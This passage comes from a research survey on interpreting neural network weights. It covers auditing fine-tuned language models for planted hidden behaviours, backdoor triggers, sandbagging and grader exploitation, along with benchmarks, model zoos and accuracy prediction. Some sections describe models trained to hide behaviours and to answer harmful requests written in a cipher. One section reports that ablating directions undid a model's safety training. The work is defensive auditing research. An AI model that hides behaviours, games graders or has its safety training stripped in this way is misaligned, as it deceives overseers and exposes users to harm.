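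*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a harder test of such methods. It contains 56 language models with planted behaviours that they do not disclose when asked. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user and having hidden loyalties. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* explains that the benchmark combines two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which gives four models per behaviour. All are LoRA fine-tunes.

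*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference in these models. For example, if a weight difference has singular values of 9, 3, 3 and 1, it keeps only the direction with value 9, which accounts for 81% of the difference's squared size. This truncation isolated the planted behaviours, which suggests that fine-tuning had concentrated them in very few directions. An auditor presumably still has to run the truncated model to identify the behaviour.

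### Isolating a trait by subtraction

A weight difference mixes the trait of interest with everything else that training changed, such as the format of the answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* removes much of the rest by making two small fine-tunes, one that induces the trait and one that induces its opposite, and subtracting their weight differences:

w = Δ₊ − Δ₋

Suppose fine-tuning a model to show a trait changes its weights by Δ₊ = (3, 2, 0), and fine-tuning it to show the opposite changes them by Δ₋ = (3, −2, 0). Subtracting the second change from the first cancels the shared change in the first weight and leaves w = (0, 4, 0). Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. This worked for traits such as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The effect often generalised further than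 activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs. The direction w is used in the same way as the "beard" direction for face adapters, but finding it takes two fine-tunes instead of thousands of labelled ones.

Preliminary evidence also suggests that such directions can help detect a worrying trait as it emerges in training, without inputs on which the model behaves badly. One way to do this would be to compare w with the weight change so far. An update of (1, 2, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the example w, while (2, 0, 1) has a similarity of zero. However, someone must first suspect the trait and train both fine-tunes, so weight arithmetic is better for testing for a known trait than for discovering an unknown one.

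### Training a model to report its own changes

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, produces answers in words. It starts with many fine-tunes M₁, M₂, … of one base model, each with a known description yᵢ. It then trains a single LoRA adapter A to minimise:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ + A, question q, answer yᵢ)

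The fine-tunes stay fixed. If training succeeds, adding A to a new fine-tune and asking q produces a description of what that fine-tune has learned.

For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 adapters, each of which causes a model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt begins with a secret code. They trained A on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades for a Qwen3 model with four billion weights. The invisible-character triggers did not occur in training.

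| Method | Secret code | Invisible character at start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tune directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Ask it 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

DIT therefore describes hidden topics well without being given the trigger, but it could not recover the trigger. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to output the three-digit code, it got none of 100 right for each of five base models, about what random guessing would achieve. They suggest that finding the trigger may be inherently harder than describing the topic, just as it is harder to work out a program's password than to see what the password-protected program can output.

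DIT also learned to summarise news stories from adapters trained on them, with an average grade of 4.22. But each DIT adapter did poorly on the other's task. The one for news scored 1.22 on hidden topics, and the one for hidden topics scored 1.25 on news, hardly better than asking the fine-tune directly.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained on a much wider range of behaviours and on larger models, mostly Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Their eight categories of fine-tuned model include backdoors, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance. They added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones.

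On AuditBench, an automated investigator with access to the introspection adapter identified the planted behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator made ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct. When the models were questioned directly, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56. The adapter had not been trained on any of these models, and their makers had trained them not to confess, so the results are good evidence that it generalises.

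The descriptions can still omit the most important facts about a model. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automated grader. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with two for the model on its own, but its descriptions never included the underlying aim of scoring well with the grader. In another test, nine models answered harmful requests written in a secret cipher. The adapter helped to identify seven of them as willing to comply with such requests, but its descriptions left out the cipher.

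The adapter also invents behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to AuditBench models that do not deliberately underperform, 15.8% of the responses claimed that they did. The rate was 33.0% for two models that do, so a single such report is weak evidence. The invented behaviours tend to come from the training set. Including harmless role-play in that set lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had learned to expect harmless behaviour.

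An adapter can also memorise its training models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that the training loss of a DIT-style adapter fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while its performance on AuditBench peaked early. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes and combining their descriptions, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. The extra examples also helped on fine-tunes for 90 ordinary language tasks, including fine-tunes made with unfamiliar learning rates and adapter ranks. However, descriptions of all 90 tasks had appeared in the training set, so this second test measures only how well the adapter recognises known tasks.

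These adapters run attached to the fine-tuned model, whose activations already reflect the weight change, whereas earlier encoders read a weight file directly. Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT responds mainly to weights or to activations, but the results of Shenoy and colleagues suggest activations. Adding one fixed vector to a smaller model's internal state at a single layer more than doubled its rate of correct reports. Such a small addition could hardly decode an arbitrary weight change. It more likely prompts the model to report information already available in its activations.

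### Giving adapter weights to another language model

*LoRAcles* (2026) trains a language model, called a LoRAcle, to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them without running the fine-tuned model. This training needs no hand-written labels. The developers train many adapters on small sets of documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapters alone. In an example from the *LoRAcles* collection on Hugging Face, the correct answer is that the fine-tuned model learned practical advice on managing asthma.

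According to the model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, it takes the 16 strongest directions from each of seven types of matrix in each of 48 layers. It turns each direction into one token, so an adapter becomes 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 tokens. It uses input directions for matrices that read the model's internal state and output directions for matrices that write to it. It adds these directions to the LoRAcle's own internal state after an early layer. This works only if the LoRAcle and the target share a base model.

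The same card reports a control on 181 new adapters. It measures how well the LoRAcle predicts the correct answer when it receives different tokens. A lower loss means a better prediction.

| Tokens supplied | Loss |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

Each word or part of a word in the correct answer was about 2.4 times as probable with the right adapter's tokens as with another's. Random tokens gave a better result than the wrong adapter's tokens, which suggests that the LoRAcle's answers depend on the weights even when that makes them wrong. This comparison is stronger evidence that the LoRAcle decodes the weights than a good score alone, because a language model can often guess a plausible answer from the question. According to the card, the LoRAcle usually gets the topic right but may attach a fact to the wrong person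 or thing.

*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, after training on up to 100,000 adapters, but the scores of individual versions depend heavily on how answers are counted. The version described in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, by the Hugging Face user ceselder, scored 48.2% when one correct answer in six was enough and 13.1% when each answer was scored separately. Six independent tries with a 13.1% chance each would include at least one correct answer 57% of the time. Grading against loosely worded descriptions of the behaviours raised scores by a further factor of 1.3 to 2.5. A better version from April 2026, described in *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), scored 78.6% and 56.0% by the same two rules. These figures are not comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, which came from an investigator with ten guesses.

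The number of directions also matters. The earlier version found the behaviour in five of the 56 models when it was given only the strongest direction from each matrix, and in 20 when it was given 16 directions. The success of truncation had suggested that one direction holds most of the behaviour. Perhaps one direction is enough to produce the behaviour but not enough for this LoRAcle to recognise it.

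LoRAcles can sometimes describe a backdoor's trigger, which DIT could not. The April version recovered 12 of 20 triggers in at least one of four answers, and 30% of its individual answers were correct. However, the tasks differ, since *LoRAcles* reports success on semantic triggers, which depend on the prompt's meaning, whereas DIT had to recover three random digits.

*LoRAcles* acknowledges that its models tend to hallucinate and pick up only the most salient change, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. This is a serious gap for safety. If a developer trains a model mostly on medical questions and plants one rare harmful behaviour, the description "trained on medical advice" could be true but leave out the behaviour the auditor needs to know about.

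### Reading raw weights without a base model

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) also do without the base model. They turn each row of every weight matrix in a tiny transformer into a token, then give these tokens to Qwen 2.5, a language model with three billion weights, with a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" They trained Qwen to answer using about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless defect and no backdoors.

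The oracle screens for backdoors by answering 13 questions about each network, and suspicious answers raise the network's score. The AUROC was 0.93 on backdoors triggered by the first token, and 0.81 overall in a separate test that mixed four kinds of attack. The table compares the oracle with a hand-made statistic that measures how strongly the attention layer passes information along.

| Attack | Oracle | Hand-made statistic |
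|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Same, trained to evade statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The statistic does well on the attack it suits and fails on two others, while the oracle is fairly good on all four. Many spectral backdoor detectors lack this zero-shot ability. But the networks have only about 2,000 weights. Catching 94% of the first kind of backdoor also meant wrongly flagging 20% of clean networks, which is far too many for a repository where backdoors are rare. The oracle's short answers come from a fixed vocabulary, so it is closer to a flexible classifier than to a system that writes descriptions.

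### Language models with no special training

In November 2026 Takehi and others reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, could tell from a small network's weights alone which game it had learned to play. But it could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic until it could inspect their attention patterns. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, asked whether such successes come from reading the weights or from recognising a familiar set-up. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text, and no tools.

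Claude was good at local arithmetic, such as working out that one network had received about three training updates. In the usual software, the running estimate of a layer's variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 point to three updates. Claude also correctly named CIFAR-10, with about 90% confidence, and found that the final layer separated four outputs from the other six. These are CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes and six animal classes.

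Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, without changing what the network does. Claude found the four outputs in their new places but named them according to the standard CIFAR-10 order, so its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. It described outputs for cars, ships and trucks as four-legged animals. It had worked out the grouping from the weights and apparently taken the names from memory.

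Claude made similar mistakes with networks trained on unfamiliar data. It identified networks for Japanese characters as classifiers of ordinary digits, and networks for fast food as CIFAR-10 classifiers. It was 70% confident that a network for satellite images, which was 99.6% accurate at its own task, had learned animal photographs, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most tests only once, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. Still, moving the labels is a simple and informative control, and correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence of understanding.

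Language models read weights better with numerical tools. *WeightBench* has ten tasks, such as identifying what a small network was trained to control or what concept a fine-tune has learned. The models may analyse the weights with code but may not run the network. The benchmark also shuffles or rotates the networks' internal coordinates so that remembering positions doesn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928, Claude Opus 5.5 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.470, from one or two attempts per task.

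Other tasks test whether a model can tell if an edit could restore an ability that a network is missing. This depends on whether the network has the ability but something blocks it, or never learned it. For safety, this distinction can matter more than the topic the network was trained on, because a blocked dangerous ability may be easy to restore. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260.

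### Which results support which claim?

| Work | What the reader receives | Decoding from weights | True descriptions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weight difference and activations | Yes | Some, confirmed by running the models | Partial |
| Goel and colleagues | The running fine-tune | Indirect | Yes, for planted topics | No |
| Shenoy and colleagues | The running fine-tune | Indirect | Often, with inventions | No |
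| *LoRAcles* | Directions from an adapter | Yes | Often, with inventions | No |
| Kabra and colleagues | All weights of a tiny network | Yes | Short answers only | Partial |
| Ahmed | All weights as text | Yes, for simple patterns | Mainly for a famous dataset | No |

Decoding has the strongest support. The evidence that descriptions are true comes mostly from behaviours that researchers planted, so a grader can check the answer against a known truth. With an unknown fine-tune, the auditor has to test each description by running the model, which is possible only if the description is specific. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examined similar systems that read activations, and found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When pushed to be specific, the systems hallucinated confidently.

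An explanation requires intervening in the network. Zhong and Raghunathan did this by removing the part of an activation a that lies along a direction u:

a − (a·u)u

Removing the component of a = (5, 0) along u = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to u. In a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, removing directions this way recovered 77% of its original performance on a biology test and 39% on a cybersecurity test. In another model, removing directions and adding a short phrase to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. The directions therefore help cause the behaviour, and a tool for auditing safety training can also be used to undo it.

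*From LoRA to Language* tried to locate a behaviour by keeping only part of an adapter. The full adapter scored 0.90 both for winning games and for following a rule it had presumably been trained on. With only the changes to the feed-forward layers, both scores were 0.92. With only the changes to attention, it scored 0.77 for winning but 0.07 for the rule. Following the rule therefore depends on the feed-forward layers, although this result does not show how they implement it.

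Kabra and colleagues came closest to following a whole computation. Before training their oracle to find defects, they trained Qwen to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights. When Qwen had to compute a whole feed-forward block at once, accuracy stalled at 45%, which Qwen could reach by ignoring the block's weights and using a value that bypasses them. They then had Qwen perform one matrix multiplication at a time while ordinary code did the rest, and accuracy on new networks reached 99%. But the backdoor oracle had an AUROC of 0.73 when its training started from this simulator, compared with 0.81 when it didn't. The oracle seems to detect backdoors from statistical signs in the weights rather than by working out what the network computes.

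## Do the results hold for larger models and unfamiliar collections?

The results often do not hold. In the best recent tests, predictors of a network's accuracy worked well on new networks made in the same way as those they were trained on, and fairly well on new architectures of a familiar size. They did much worse on networks from an unfamiliar base model and on networks larger than any they were trained on.

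Most of these predictors learn from model zoos, whose builders fix most of the choices that vary among public models. If every network in a zoo is trained with the same optimiser and regularisation, for example, large weights may reliably indicate long training and high accuracy. On a public site, large weights may only indicate that a developer used a different optimiser. A predictor that relies on weight size can therefore work throughout the zoo but fail on models from outside it.

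### What varies in each collection

In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues argue that benchmarks lag behind the models people use. They criticise a zoo of ResNet-18 image classifiers that Schürholt and others released in 2022. Its networks differ only in their random seed, so a predictor has little to learn from except seed noise. They also note that an earlier zoo of vision transformers has too few publicly released models to serve as a benchmark. In response, they built four new zoos, which the table compares with older collections.

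| Collection | Size | Weights in each | What varies | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo | About 120,000 networks | 4,970 | Dataset, training settings | Spotting failed runs or good settings |
| CNN Wild Park | 117,241 checkpoints of 2,800 networks | Varies | Architecture | Recognising good architectures |
| Earlier ResNet-18 zoo | About 1,000 examples per dataset | About 12 million | Seed, length of training | Estimating the length of training |
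| New ResNet-18 zoo | 16,000 checkpoints of 1,600 networks | 11.2 million | Learning rate, weight decay, seed | Estimating the settings |
| New vision transformer (ViT) zoo | 3,640 checkpoints of 728 networks | 21.7 million | Base model, optimiser, settings | Recognising the base model |
| Varying ViT zoo | 5,075 checkpoints of 1,015 networks | 2.0–85.9 million | Architecture, base model, settings | Recognising either of the first two |
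| Backdoored ResNet-18 zoo | 600 networks | 11.2 million | Attack, share of poisoned images, target class | Features of a familiar attack |
| Face adapters | 64,974 adapters | 99,648 | Person in the pictures | Recognising a person from training |
| Concept adapters | 100,000 adapters | 99,648 | Subject of the photographs | Class name in the training prompt |
| PADBench | 13,300 adapters | Varies | Language model, type of backdoor | Features of a familiar attack |

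The earlier ResNet-18 zoo contains a checkpoint for every pass through the training data. Accuracy normally rises during training, so a predictor can score well on this zoo by estimating how long a network has trained. This may partly explain the R² of about 0.80 that SANE and the layer statistics reached on ResNet-18s.

In a zoo that varies only the seed, however, all the networks share the same settings. If we compare them at the same point in training, a successful predictor of accuracy must be using something other than the settings. The new ResNet-18 zoo varies the learning rate by up to a factor of 100 and weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training, by up to a factor of 10,000. This produces networks of very different quality, but both settings probably affect the size of the weights, so an encoder could use weight size to infer the settings and, from them, accuracy.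 Kalogeropoulos and colleagues do not compare their encoders with a predictor that uses only the settings, so we don't know how well this shortcut would work.

They did keep all the checkpoints of each training run on the same side of the split between training and test data. In the ViT zoo, this still leaves near-duplicates across the split. Each of its five base models has 96 combinations of optimiser and settings, and some combinations have two runs with different seeds. The numbers of runs imply that about 68% of the networks must share their base model and all their settings with another network. Since 70% of the runs are in the training set, nearly half of the test networks should have a counterpart there that differs only in its seed.

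### Summarising a network layer by layer

The graph encoders described earlier keep a list of numbers for every weight and update it in every round of message passing. This becomes impractical for large networks. A network from the new ViT zoo has 19.8 million edges, and a second round of message passing did not fit on a graphics processor with 64 gigabytes of memory.

The encoder of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, H-GMN, shrinks the graph early:

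1. Turn the target network into a graph in the usual way, and run one round of message passing.
2. Merge all the nodes of a layer into one node, and all the edges of a weight matrix into one edge. A small trainable network computes each merged list from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the originals.
3. Run further rounds on this much smaller graph, in which each node stands for a layer.
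4. For a ResNet, optionally merge the layers of each block as well. For a transformer, merge the neurons of each attention head first, then the heads of each layer.
5. Combine what remains into an embedding, and predict the label from it.

Merging reduces a ResNet-18 from 10,125 nodes and 1,405,184 edges to 43 nodes and 50 edges, and then to 10 nodes and 9 edges. It also makes the embedding invariant to neuron order, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did not test other symmetries, such as continuous changes to query and key matrices.

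For a network with L layers of d neurons each, one round on the full graph stores roughly L·d²·w numbers, where w is the length of each list, while one round on the layer graph stores roughly L·w. With L = 10, d = 500 and w = 50, that is 125 million numbers compared with 500. Adding more rounds after the first therefore takes almost no extra memory.

Another version of the encoder replaces the first round with a layer much like the four-coefficient one described earlier, which cuts training memory by about 60%. It was the only encoder in the scaling test that could process a transformer with 86 million weights on one graphics processor.

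### How the older methods rank

The table gives Kendall's τ for ranking networks by accuracy. The H-GMN column is for the three-level version with the less compute-intensive first layer. The small transformers come from an earlier zoo of digit classifiers with about 20,000 weights each.

| Test | Layer statistics | SANE | Graph encoder | H-GMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all training examples | 0.837 | 0.633 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
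| ResNet-18, 10% of training examples | 0.677 | 0.584 | 0.744 | 0.860 |
| Small transformers | 0.879 | – | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| New ViT zoo | 0.877 | – | 0.804 | 0.929 |
| Varying ViT zoo, new architectures | 0.795 | – | 0.577 | 0.849 |

The ordinary graph encoder beats the layer statistics on ResNets and small transformers but loses to them on both collections of larger transformers. Each round of message passing carries information only to neighbouring nodes, and on the new ViT zoo only one round fit in memory. On the small transformers, where more rounds fit, going from two to eight raised the graph encoder's τ from 0.856 to 0.916. H-GMN's main advantage therefore seems to be that it can relate distant layers using little memory. Extra parameters don't explain the advantage, since a version of H-GMN no larger than the graph encoder scored 0.936 on the new ViT zoo in a single run.

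SANE's scores are less informative because it was trained on only about a fifth as many checkpoints as in its original tests. The comparison mostly shows that it needs a lot of data.

Removing the round of message passing over individual weights made almost no difference on the ResNets. H-GMN still scored 0.898 with all the training examples and 0.851 with 10% of them. For accuracy in this zoo, an encoder gains more from relating the summaries of different layers than from knowing how individual weights connect. A predictor given only a list of statistics has to learn how to relate the layers from scratch.

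The layer statistics did even better at predicting robustness, measured by the errors a network makes on images with 19 types of corruption. On the ResNets, their τ was 0.864 with all the training examples, compared with 0.868 for H-GMN. With 10% of the examples, their τ was slightly higher than H-GMN's, at 0.847 compared with 0.839.

They also came close to a perfect score on backdoors. Each backdoored ResNet-18 has a clean twin with the same settings and seed, and both are always on the same side of the split, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the training recipe. Of the three attacks, one puts an opaque patch in the corner of the image, one adds a faint patch, and one slightly warps the whole image.

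| Method | Opaque patch | Faint patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph encoder | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| H-GMN with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

These AUROC scores apply only to attacks that the detector saw in training, and the attacker poisoned at least 5% of the training images in every case. The scores do not show whether the detector would fail on unseen attacks, as other detectors did.

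### New base models and larger networks

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues ran a harder test on the new ViT zoo. They held out all networks descended from one of the five base models, trained the predictors on the rest, and tested them on the held-out networks. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on the Varying ViT zoo. All scores are Kendall's τ.

| Test networks | Layer statistics | Graph encoder | H-GMN |
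|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar base models | 0.855 | 0.821 | 0.885 |
| The same networks, ranked within each base model | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.802 |
| Unfamiliar base model | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| Architectures larger than any in training | 0.445 | 0.079 | 0.207 |

The drop between the first two rows shows that each score comes partly from recognising which base models tend to produce accurate networks, which does not help with a new base model. H-GMN's τ of 0.203 means it ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. The layer statistics did no better than guessing. R² was negative for all three methods, so none of them gave useful estimates of accuracy.

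The test left out only one base model, and another might have been easier. The result is still a serious warning for anyone applying a predictor to a public repository, where new base models keep appearing.

The larger networks had 60 to 86 million weights, compared with at most 48 million for the training networks. The layer statistics ranked the larger networks best, with about 72% of pairs in the right order, but their estimates of accuracy were far off (an R² of −1.11). H-GMN's estimates were hardly useful either, with an R² of 0.05. The larger networks were also more accurate, averaging 83% compared with 55% for the training networks, so the predictors had to estimate accuracies that were rare in their training data. Comparing large and small networks of similar accuracy would show how much size matters by itself.

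In *Weight Space Representation Learning on Diverse NeRF Architectures*, Ballerini and colleagues trained a graph encoder on neural radiance fields, which are networks that each store one 3D object or scene. The encoder can process architectures that were absent from its training. However, a network's function determines the shape and appearance of the object it stores, while a model's accuracy also depends on test data that the encoder never receives.

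Even a network with 86 million weights is small compared with a language model with billions, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder is not yet ready for that scale. Most trained encoders for language models avoid this problem by using only adapters or weight differences from one base model, while *Weight Oracles* reads complete networks but only tiny ones. The ancestry tests work on complete models with billions of weights, and they can't overfit to a zoo because they compare two models by a fixed procedure.

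### Does a larger or more varied training collection help?

In *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) trained SANE on several zoos at once. The original SANE standardises each layer over the whole zoo, which works only if all the networks have matching layers. They instead divided the error on each token by the spread of that token's own weights.

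This calculation has to ignore the zeros that pad short tokens. If a token is (−1, 1, 0, 0) and the two zeros are padding, the variance of the real weights is 1, but including the padding lowers it to 0.5. Dividing the squared error by 0.5 instead of 1 would double this token's influence on training.

Falk and colleagues used each encoder's decoder to generate ResNet-18s, and judged the encoder by how accurate these networks were without further training. The table gives their average accuracy.

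| Networks used to train SANE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | House numbers | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trained on CIFAR-10 | 30.2% | 14.9% | 8.5% | 18.9% | 43.9% |
| 100 trained on CIFAR-100 | 18.5% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Both groups | 62.5% | 32.0% | 27.2% | 53.9% | 72.1% |

The combined zoo did far better than the single zoos on all five datasets, including the three that neither group of networks had been trained on. But it was also twice as large. The single zoos scored substantially higher when Falk and colleagues enlarged them to the same size, but the combined zoo still did clearly better, so both size and variety help.

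The number of networks and the number of datasets also interact. In experiments with 50 to 300 networks, adding networks trained on the same dataset stopped helping sooner than adding networks trained on different ones. But with too few networks, spreading them over more datasets made the results worse. SANE did better on unfamiliar datasets whose number of classes matched that of its training zoo, so some of the apparent transfer may depend on the shape of the final layer.

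These results concern generation. They suggest that variety would help prediction too, but they don't measure that effect, and the Tetris zoo showed that an embedding can be good for rebuilding networks but poor for predicting their properties. In addition, the mixed ResNet zoos varied the dataset but not the architecture.

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* removes that restriction by training one encoder on arbitrary models from Hugging Face. The encoder can generate networks for more than 30 combinations of architecture and dataset, from ResNets to the language model GPT-2. This is good evidence that self-supervised training does not need a purpose-built zoo. Predicting a property would still require labelled models, which are scarce on public sites, and a careful split between training and test models, because many models in a random public selection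 are closely related.

### Overfitting and artificial examples

Weight-space encoders overfit easily because they have few examples to learn from and each example is very large. The training set of the new ResNet-18 zoo has 1,120 training runs, and each network has 11.2 million weights, so an encoder can find many patterns that fit those runs by chance.

Datasets of networks that represent images (INRs) can also lack variety because they usually contain one network per image, although many different sets of weights would produce the same image. An encoder can then learn quirks of one training run as if they were features of the image. This would explain why DWSNets improved when each clothing image had ten INRs instead of one.

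Training many more networks is expensive, so Shamsian and others proposed a cheaper remedy in *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (2024). Their method adapts mixup, a technique from image classification that blends two training examples and their labels. For networks, the blend is the interpolation that Han and colleagues describe:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

With λ = 0.7, a weight of 2.0 in the first network and the corresponding weight of 3.0 in the second blend to 2.3. If the first network draws a shirt and the second a coat, the usual mixup label is 70% shirt and 30% coat. The encoder can no longer rely on exact weight values from one run, because each blend is different.

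As the two-neuron example showed, networks usually need to be aligned before they are blended. Even then, mixup can mislabel the blend when the label is accuracy. Falk and colleagues found that averages of independently trained networks were less accurate than the originals, with or without alignment, and got worse as more networks were averaged. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate, their blend might be only 60% accurate, but mixup would label it 90%. Mixup is better suited to labels that describe what a network learned, such as the content of an image.

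*WaXup* showed that blending can also help with fine-tuned language models, whose shared base makes alignment unnecessary.

### Common benchmarks and how to read a score

Groups in this field often test their methods on different collections with different baselines, so their scores can't be ranked. In a position paper for NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Ettling and others call for unified benchmarking and offer a taxonomy of evaluation practices. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) lists it under the title *Weight space learning needs to unify benchmarking!*

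Shared zoos are one way to make scores comparable. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) offers one as a standardised test set. It covers many architectures and stages of training, and includes measurements of how the loss changes around each network's weights. But methods developed on the same zoo can become specialised to it, as the TrojAI detectors did to particular rounds, so a common benchmark also needs test models that developers have not seen.

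Until such benchmarks are in general use, three questions help in judging a score:

1. **Did related models stay on the same side of the split?** Relatives include checkpoints of one run, networks with identical settings and adapters for the same person. *Adapters as Data*, for example, allowed the same people into both the training and test sets.
2. **How well did a simple baseline do?** Layer statistics are cheap to compute and often come close to the best encoder. For accuracy, the training settings alone make another useful baseline.
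3. **Did the test leave out a whole family, dataset or method?** The right choice depends on the intended use. Someone searching a public site needs a predictor that works on new base models, while someone screening uploads needs a detector that works on new attacks. Success on one kind of unfamiliar model is weak evidence about the other.
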